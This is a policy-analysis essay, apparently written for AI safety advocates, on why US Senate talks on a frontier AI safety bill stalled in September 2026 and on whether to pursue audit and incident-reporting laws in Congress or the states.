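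*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones in the animal rights and climate movements. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics such as destroying property, but not when it only made radical demands. These results give little reason to expect that proposing a ban will by itself make audits more popular, though the participants were members of the public and legislators may react differently.

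The feared backlash hasn't happened so far either. Obernolte had five cosponsors on the FRONTIER Act in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and 11 from both parties by mid-November. Coxon's resignation and the election came in between, so the ban may have slowed the growth in cosponsors, helped it or made no difference. Better evidence will be whether the Republican cosponsors sign on again in 2027 and whether opponents of audits start mentioning Sanders.

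An organisation that wants a ban can still support a modest bill, as long as it tells congressional offices what the bill would leave undone. It should also press for terms that make Congress revisit the subject. Under the June draft, the transparency and auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date is risky because a hostile Congress could let the law lapse. A safer version would keep the duties in force, let officials lower the threshold as well as raise it, and require an annual report to Congress on which dangers the law still doesn't cover.

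## Why strong interest did not produce a law: the Senate talks of September 2026

In September 2026, three senators well placed to advance an AI safety bill were working on one. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, could offer it floor time. Ted Cruz chaired the committee that would consider it, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, could seek votes in her own party. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that unnamed sources saw the senators' draft as the only option with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. They did not introduce it, and on 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill.

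### What the draft reportedly contained

The senators never published the bill's text, so the public knows its terms only from people who described them to reporters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the first detailed account, which Reuters published on 11 September. The account came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and a person familiar with them. Such sources sometimes describe a draft as they would like it to turn out, so the reported terms are best treated as approximate.

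The bill would have covered only the most capable models. Their developers would have owed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could have challenged that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

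The effect of the duty of care depended largely on what "reasonable" meant, which Reuters could not determine. The law would change little if a developer could meet the duty by following a safety plan it had written itself, but it would come close to a licensing system if government auditors decided what was reasonable and could delay a release until they were satisfied. Two senators could therefore both support a "duty of care" in public and mean very different things by it.

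The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have over model releases. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had described the aim more narrowly, as preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes.

Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. Thune and Cruz needed Democratic votes to pass a bill, and many Democrats would look to her for a judgement on it.

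### Three weeks in September

Cantwell made her concerns public on 9 September, the day before the report of momentum. By 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) was predicting a "rocky road" because the senators differed over how far to go. The talks continued, and Thune told reporters he had spoken with Klobuchar about the bill on the night of Saturday the 12th, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Thune, the majority leader, was probably serious about the bill, since he was discussing it on a weekend night.

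On Monday the 14th, Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had the powers it needed over AI companies. But Thune said the same day that Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

The senators in charge sounded much less confident on Tuesday. Thune still thought the bill was the right approach but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, the majority whip, who counts Republican votes, told Roll Call he did not see a solution ready for a vote. Cruz said his committee was working towards a possible markup, and that the question was whether the two parties could agree. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

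Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders the same Tuesday for a vote on their own bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. In a letter obtained by Solender, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that the recent hacking incidents had removed any lingering doubt about what AI agents could do. Unlike the negotiators, they had a published text and a sponsor from each party. But Thune, the leader who would have had to find time for their bill, was writing a different one.

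By Wednesday the 16th, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the election "essentially shut". That day, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. Both men are Republicans, so party loyalty doesn't explain why the request failed.

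Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before leaving for six weeks. Once the House left, even a Senate vote could not have produced a law before the election.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that Cruz and Klobuchar had both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session (the weeks between the election and the new Congress). He said he found this frustrating.

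### The AI Safety Board bill

Later that day, Mark Warner of Virginia tried to bypass the talks by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill so new that it had no number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the request and the exchange that followed.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Trump's June order on voluntary reviews gave the government up to 30 days with a model. Warner's bill would have made early access compulsory and somewhat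 longer.

He called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said he had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress could stand still. Two Democrats spoke in support of the bill: Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

Cruz objected, and a single objection was enough to block Warner's bill. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on a bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without involving both sides.

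Cruz's complaint about haste had some force. No committee had held a hearing on the text or amended it, and the Senate would have been creating a regulator without a recorded vote. The idea was at least familiar, because Warner had proposed a related "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" in a July bill (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Warner has been in the Senate since 2009 and can hardly have expected all his colleagues to agree to his request. It was more useful as a way to make opponents state their reasons. Cruz had to give his in public, and they are the clearest statement of what a Republican negotiator wanted.

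### The White House accord

Trump had lunch with technology executives the same day, and the White House afterwards released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to AP, the signatories were Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They agreed that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that internal and external auditors should assess safety. The accord is voluntary, but it states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

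Some Republicans treated such commitments as a first step. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation and spoke of "getting the process started". Two weeks earlier, he had suggested that the industry work out what it needed to do, and Congress could then write some of it into law. This could work because a company that already pays for outside audits has less reason to fight a law requiring them and may want the law to bind competitors that skip them.

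Others expected voluntary commitments to replace legislation. Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles without committing the House to any bill. Trump told reporters there was widespread agreement on "self-regulation", with the Justice Department and the FBI in reserve, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Before the meeting, Chuck Schumer warned that it would be "a flop" unless it produced real guardrails, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. On the Senate floor, Schatz asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

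The line about codifying allows either reading, but it is a weak promise because it sets no date and gives nobody the job of deciding when to codify. By 4 December, no federal law had made the commitments mandatory. So far the accord has worked as a substitute for a law, whatever some of its supporters intended. That could change in January, and a senator who wants a law on outside audits can now point out that six chief executives have accepted the principle.

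### October and November

Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate had just passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, so his colleagues objected to this proposal rather than to him.

On 7 October, Cantwell published a framework of six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, welcomed the framework's reliance on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which usually issues voluntary guidance, but criticized it for not addressing differing state laws. The framework therefore left out one of the conditions Cruz had named on the Senate floor eight days earlier.

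The Democrats' victory in November put Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee and will end Thune's control of the floor. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz no longer talked about a lame-duck markup. He hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress" and said bipartisan conversations about it had begun. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs for January. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune do not appear to have introduced their draft by 4 December. If they try to revive it, Democrats will have more say over its terms.

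### Why the talks failed

The negotiators said they had no bill because they had not agreed. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why three senators who all wanted a bill could not settle on one during the most favourable month AI safety had ever had in Congress.

The scope of the government's power was almost certainly part of the reason the talks produced no law. Reporters heard about the issue from 11 September onwards, and Cruz raised it again when he objected to Warner's bill. He complained that the bill would give the Commerce Department too much authority, yet the draft he was negotiating reportedly let the commerce secretary demand evidence from developers and send in auditors. The sources may have described terms that Democrats wanted and Cruz had never accepted, or Cruz may have been willing to accept those powers as long as a judge had the final say. Either way, the senators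 still had to decide who would make the final decision on whether a model was safe.

Cruz does support some duties on AI companies. That summer, his committee unanimously approved a bill he had written with Schatz to make companies offer parents control over their children's use of chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. A few weeks later, the two men could not agree on a board that would examine models before anyone could use them.

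Preemption made any compromise harder for Democrats to accept. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that Schatz and Kim both signed on in March to a bill to repeal Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Cruz wanted federal standards to address those same laws. But the reported draft would have displaced state laws only on certain risks, which is far narrower than the moratorium the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. Cantwell, too, objected to preemption only when the federal standard was too weak. This suggests that the dispute over preemption was tied to the dispute over how strong federal regulation should be. Democrats might have given up some state laws for a strong federal regulator, but Cruz resisted creating one while still asking them to give up the laws.

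Trump's opposition made a deal less valuable to everyone. Reuters judged that the bill faced "long odds" even if Congress passed it, because his comments on 14 September implied he would not sign. A Republican senator who voted for it would have annoyed the president and probably got no law in return. But Thune publicly contradicted Trump's position on 14 September, and Cruz was still claiming to want a bill two weeks later. Trump's opposition explains Johnson's inaction in the House better than it explains the standstill in the Senate. The accord explains even less, since Cruz and Klobuchar had described the standstill before the White House released the accord. However, Johnson had announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning the AI companies' leaders, and expecting that meeting could have given some Republicans a reason to wait.

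The election calendar does not seem to fully explain why the talks produced no law, though Barrasso did mention the shortage of time. The talks had begun well before September. According to Stan, Cruz had cancelled a markup scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The Senate also had time to return to the safety draft in November, after the election. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting and the cost of powering data centers, as Crowell & Moring notes, so it was willing to take up a bill connected with AI.

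The election mattered more because of what the parties expected from it. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that a broad group of Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final bill. Cantwell, asked then whether Congress could pass something in 2026, answered, "It's June." Democrats went on to win both chambers, and in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Klobuchar was the Democrat who kept negotiating, but she was trying to persuade colleagues to accept a compromise when they had good reason to expect better terms in four months. The evidence doesn't prove that she delayed on purpose.

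The rival bills were probably more a result of the failure to agree than a cause of it. By the end of the month, senators could choose between at least four other approaches, from Kennedy's kill switch to the Sanders-Casar ban, and none had enough support to pass. Members could back one of these and look active on AI without accepting the terms of the Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft, the only bill the majority leader supported. But Kennedy and Warner each used only a short part of one day on the floor, and no report describes a senator abandoning the draft for a competitor. A finished agreement would probably have won over several of the rival sponsors, as Trahan and Obernolte's bill won over some critics of its first version.

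Companies' influence is the hardest cause to judge, because most lobbying happens in private. In public, they were divided. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that Congress should pass national safety rules before it adjourned and prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". He added, "The AI policy window is open, for now." Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI also called for caution and more oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

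A company commits itself to very little by calling for regulation when nobody has published the bill. The frontier developers knew more about the draft than the public did. Gold reported that they and some advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff comments on it, but it is not known whether they asked for stronger or weaker auditors. The industry had long wanted relief from state laws, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had praised the House draft in June for setting a national standard, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. OpenAI was by then urging Congress to build on existing state measures instead. Companies may have had more effect through the White House than through the Senate. The New Indian Express names Huang and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as advisers to Trump, who wanted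 unfettered development. Company lobbying may have weakened or slowed the draft, but no public evidence shows that any company stopped it.

The most likely explanation is that the senators never agreed on who would judge a model's safety or what would happen to state laws, and neither party had enough reason to compromise. Republicans doubted that Trump would sign a bill, and Democrats expected to have more power soon. This explanation is based on a few weeks of reporting and the reasons politicians chose to give, so it could easily change if the draft is published.

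### What a reader could have known on 10 September

Someone who saw only that day's headline, with its promise of momentum, would have had good grounds for hope. The involvement of a majority leader and a Republican committee chair was new, and it removed two of the usual ways for a bill to die. But several facts already available pointed to failure:

- **The claim was comparative.** A bill can be the only viable option and still be unlikely to pass. Gold's sources said it stood a chance, and did not say how large the chance was.
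- **There was no public text and no markup date.** The committee's chair had cancelled a markup before the August recess. Thune and Klobuchar had got an earlier AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, and it had not become law.
- **The committee's top Democrat had objected the day before.** Cantwell's post was public. A deal that she disliked would need other Democrats to overrule her judgement on her own committee's subject.
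- **The House was about to leave.** It had four legislative days left before the election, so both chambers would have had to pass an unpublished bill in about a week, or take it up again after the voters had changed the balance of power.
- **The White House had already chosen its approach.** It had asked Congress in March to override state AI laws, and Trump's June order made testing voluntary. His "hoax" post came later, but his preferences were already clear.
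- **Many Democrats had said in June that they would rather wait.** The election was now less than two months away, which made waiting cheaper.

Thune's support gave this bill a better chance than the few percent of an ordinary bill, though probably not much better. An advocate could have checked that estimate within days, because the sources had said the bill might appear as early as the following week. When that week ended without a text, the report of momentum was already out of date, eleven days before the negotiators admitted it.

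## Choosing between Congress and the states

By the time the Senate talks failed, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest frontier AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. The Illinois law also requires outside audits. An advocate with limited time has to choose between Congress, where one law would cover the whole country, and the states, where such laws have passed but a weaker federal law could later override them.

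### Why states have moved first

A state bill faces fewer obstacles. It usually has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor, much like a federal bill, but in most state senates a simple majority can end debate. The sponsors in California, New York and Illinois never needed the equivalent of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate in the US Senate.

Democrats also held both chambers and the governorship in all three states. But single-party control isn't enough to produce a frontier law, since Republicans held Congress and the White House throughout 2025 and 2026 without passing one. It doesn't predict state AI laws in general either. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July, 69 percent of states under full Democratic control and 61 percent of those under full Republican control had enacted at least one AI law that year.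 Jacobson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unified party control didn't explain which states adopted AI laws. Single-party control probably helps a frontier bill only when the party in control wants one.

Session limits can help or hurt a bill. Most state legislatures finish by July, and a fixed end date forces leaders to decide which bills to bring up. New York's legislators passed their bill in June 2025, as the session closed. But Utah's session lasts only 45 days, so a sponsor who needs more time has to wait a year. The three states with frontier laws have longer sessions and comparatively large staffs, which fits Schiff and Schiff's finding that offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more with emails about AI.

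Governors matter because the final bargaining over a state bill centers on one person. Sponsors can find out what the governor will sign and revise the bill to match, and companies can lobby the governor too. In Washington, the three senators had to guess what Trump would accept while also satisfying each other.

The number of state AI laws makes the states look more active on frontier safety than they are. Brennen counted 109 laws enacted in the first half of 2026, but most dealt with subjects such as chatbots, health insurers and sexual images. Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 state AI bills and classified one in four as purely procedural, meaning that they only set up task forces, studies or reports rather than regulate AI.

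### From SB 1047 to annual audits

California's legislature passed the first major frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have required developers to be able to turn their models off. Much of the industry opposed it, and The Hill reports that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had concerns about it.

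Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). Although a broader bill would have answered that objection, Wiener wrote a milder one, still aimed at the largest models, and Newsom signed it a year later.

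Newsom had meanwhile commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. His office presented the new law, SB 53, as building on those recommendations.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Government Technology names Meta and OpenAI among its most vocal opponents. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists two industry groups as opposed and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, as opposed unless the sponsors amended the bill.

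The sponsors gave up a good deal. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, recounts that the sponsors added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. The remaining requirements were close to what leading developers already did voluntarily. They still have value, because a company can't quietly abandon a safety plan once the law requires one.

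New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was by then waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*, used it as a precedent for their own bill. Hochul signed RAISE in December, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. Like SB 53, it applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An early version required outside audits, but after fierce opposition, developers only have to disclose whether they use them. The amendments also removed the whistleblower protections, but they made the bill stricter in at least one respect by adding loss of control to the risks that developers must address.

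Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which requires yearly third-party audits. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) counted it among the enacted laws by 3 September. It is less clear which companies backed or opposed the audits, or what the sponsors gave up to keep them. The bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and its sponsors could build on duties that two large states had already accepted.

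The main differences, drawn from CSIS's comparison, are these:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and outcome | California; Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | California; law since 2025 | New York; law since 2025 | Illinois; law since 2026 |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Ability to shut models down | Compulsory | No | No | No |
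| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

The three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

Two California bills proposed ways to oversee the auditors that compulsory audits would rely on. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify developers' safety practices. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits, a concession to companies that was in the bill from the start. It is unconfirmed whether either bill became law in 2026 or what positions the leading developers took on the final versions.

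### Bills that failed or shrank

The most informative failure is in Utah, because a Republican sponsored the bill in a state his party controls. Doug Fiefia's proposal would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, much as SB 53 does. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Utah lawmakers are now considering mandatory audits. They want to avoid expanding government, and they worry about conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. If the bill passes, it will be better evidence of bipartisan support than another law from a Democratic state.

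Republican legislators elsewhere have reason to be careful. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia wrestles with how to govern AI without stifling innovation* (2026) describes state lawmakers acting cautiously after the White House warned against excessive AI laws. Connecticut, which Democrats control, enacted whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees but not the reporting, risk assessment or audit duties. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at an early stage in June.

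Colorado retreated further, but this is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk proposals because its 2024 AI Act aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in housing, employment and education. Industry fought the act, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

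The 2024 law affected many ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, while a frontier law covers a handful of developers. A frontier bill therefore draws less local opposition, but it also has fewer obvious beneficiaries, because constituents can't see a catastrophe that was prevented.

### What state and local officials have told surveys

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The survey received 524 complete responses in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and 504 in May and June 2023. The response rate is unclear.

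Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 percent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 percent. The overall increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' increases was not, so the survey doesn't establish that Republicans moved further. The two waves also had different respondents. The answers are now dated, and local officials don't vote on state frontier bills. The survey's most lasting finding may be that many officials felt poorly informed about AI and didn't expect to make decisions on it soon.

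In a small survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues in late 2021 and early 2022, 65 percent said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred softer oversight or industry self-regulation. Support for requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products was similar in both parties, at 45 percent overall. This suggests why it is easier to pass a law requiring companies to publish a safety plan than one creating a new regulator.

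In a more recent anonymous survey, on 2 March 2026, 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly, about 30 percent of the legislature, gave their views on who should regulate AI, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Democrats preferred federal to state regulation by 73 percent to 7 percent, while Republicans preferred state regulation by 40 percent to 28 percent. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so a few more replies could have changed them considerably. Still, the Republicans surveyed do not appear to be waiting for the federal government to override state law.

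Congressional aides also seem reluctant to choose one level of government. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57 percent supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. That wording is hard to reject, and the institute, a conservative research group, has argued against broad preemption. None of these results shows how many officials fear losing control of AI.

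### The preemption fight of 2025 and 2026

Attempts to override state AI laws are a harder test than a survey, because legislators had to decide what they would defend. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

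That count overstates the opposition. Cruz had promoted the moratorium but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The negotiations before the vote are better evidence of what mattered. Blackburn had been willing to accept some preemption, and her objections were about children and performers, not catastrophic risks from AI.

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties urged Congress to refuse (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). Negotiators left preemption out of the final text.

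Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would displace state laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws such as Colorado's. EPIC argued that neither the president nor the commission had the authority to cancel state laws. None of the three documents is a statute, so Congress or the courts would still have to settle the matter.

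The pressure may nevertheless have influenced what states did. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Trump's order had listed child safety and data center infrastructure as subjects that federal law should leave to the states, and state legislators were active on both. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, enacted laws on companion chatbots. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards these subjects, but notes that both would probably have attracted attention anyway. He found that the states that held back followed no simple pattern, either by party or by the broadband money they stood to lose.

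### What the resisters were defending

Most of the public resistance to preemption concerned issues other than catastrophic risk. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, a 2025 statement, cited constituents' reports of online harms and the states' role as "laboratories of democracy". Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it was constitutional to stop states from protecting their own citizens. State attorneys general also asked Congress not to block state laws. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) gives examples of laws that could be blocked, including limits on sexual deepfakes, political advertising and insurers' use of AI in healthcare claims.

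The June 2026 letter against the House's draft AI bill followed the same pattern. State lawmakers opened it by saying they had to protect "children, workers, artists and creators, families, and consumers". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI safety group, published the letter with this opening, which shows how useful the other issues are for building a coalition.

Some defenders of state laws did cite catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General's Office opposed preemption in the defense bill partly because the state had just passed SB 53, a law to guard against catastrophic harm from AI. A House letter from Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, defended SB 53 alongside laws on performers' likenesses and mental health chatbots. Both objections came from California, whose law preemption threatened most, so they may reflect loyalty to the state as much as worry about AI.

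This mixture makes the coalition large but easy to divide. Blackburn's own AI bill would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers, according to the Institute for Family Studies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also preserve state laws protecting minors. But it would block new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the frontier laws. A senator who opposed the 2025 moratorium out of concern for children could consistently support that bill. An advocate should therefore ask an office whether it would still object to preemption if Congress exempted child safety.

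Asked a similar question, Fiefia said he wants states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. So even the Republican sponsor of a state frontier bill might give up state authority over those risks for a serious federal law. He doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive one within a year.

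### Where an advocate's time goes furthest

The best argument for working in the states is that their laws have already shaped later legislation. New York adopted California's revenue threshold, Illinois added audits, and CSIS describes the shared elements of the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill. A congressional aide can defend a requirement more easily when companies already comply with it somewhere. State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal law, since a national standard could spare them from following several sets of rules.

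The same incentive creates the danger, because companies may support a federal law mainly to remove state ones, and they can then lobby to weaken it. In January 2026, a coalition asked Congress, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it developed a lasting framework. If Congress did that and then failed to agree on the framework, people would have neither state nor federal protection for a period. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze on the grounds that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

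The November election made such a trade less likely soon, because from January a bill that overrides state laws and offers little in return will need Democratic support. Trump could still veto a strong federal bill. If neither side gives way, a state law passed in 2027 could easily survive until his term ends in January 2029, although a court might strike it down. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, as Lau and colleagues note, which gives advocates more states where they can try to pass laws.

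Another copy of SB 53 would add little safety, however. Once a developer publishes its safety plan for California, anyone can read it, so a fourth state would mostly receive the same document. The copy would still have political value, because it would give more members of Congress a home-state law to defend. An advocate would do more for safety by asking a state for something that the existing laws lack, or that only one of them has, such as compulsory audits. Audit requirements need careful drafting, and Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, said at the same December panel as Fiefia that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. His members have an interest in delay, but the law does need that definition.

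Some proposals belong in Congress, however unlikely they are to pass there. A state can't control chip exports or negotiate a treaty, and a state ban on training superintelligence might only move the work elsewhere. In September, the sponsors of the three frontier laws acknowledged another limit on state action, saying that coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, but insisted that it shouldn't replace government action.

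The states are the better place to start in 2027 on audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. An advocate can reduce the risk that a weaker federal law later replaces the state's by asking the state's members of Congress, while the bill is pending, to commit publicly to federal rules at least as strict. The bill's state sponsor is often the best person to make that request, since a member of Congress may need the same voters and local allies. Drafters can also let developers satisfy the state law by complying with an equal or stricter federal one, which addresses the complaint about duplication without encouraging a weaker replacement.

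## Judging whether an opening is real and how to use it

Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and advocates will again hear that an AI safety law is close, as they did in the weeks before the September talks stalled. They can test such claims by working out how committed each office is and which stage of the process is most likely to stop the bill. They can then decide whether to push now, prepare a text for later or oppose the current proposal. Most of the numbers they use will be guesses, but writing them down makes it easier to see which guess matters most.

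### Weighing a signal

A friendly act is informative only if committed offices are much more likely to do it than polite ones. Suppose an advocate believes that 20 of every 100 similar offices are committed, meaning they would do real work for a bill, such as sponsoring it or pressing a committee chair. If 95 percent of committed offices and 80 percent of the others would give the advocate a warm meeting, the 100 offices would produce 19 warm meetings from committed offices and 64 from the rest. A warm meeting therefore raises the chance that an office is committed from 20 percent, the prior, to 19 in 83, or about 23 percent.

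Suppose instead that the member publicly endorses the proposal. If half of committed members would endorse it but only 5 percent of the others would, 10 of the 14 endorsements would come from committed offices, which raises the estimate to about 71 percent. Committed offices are ten times as likely as others to endorse the proposal, but only about 1.2 times as likely to hold a warm meeting.

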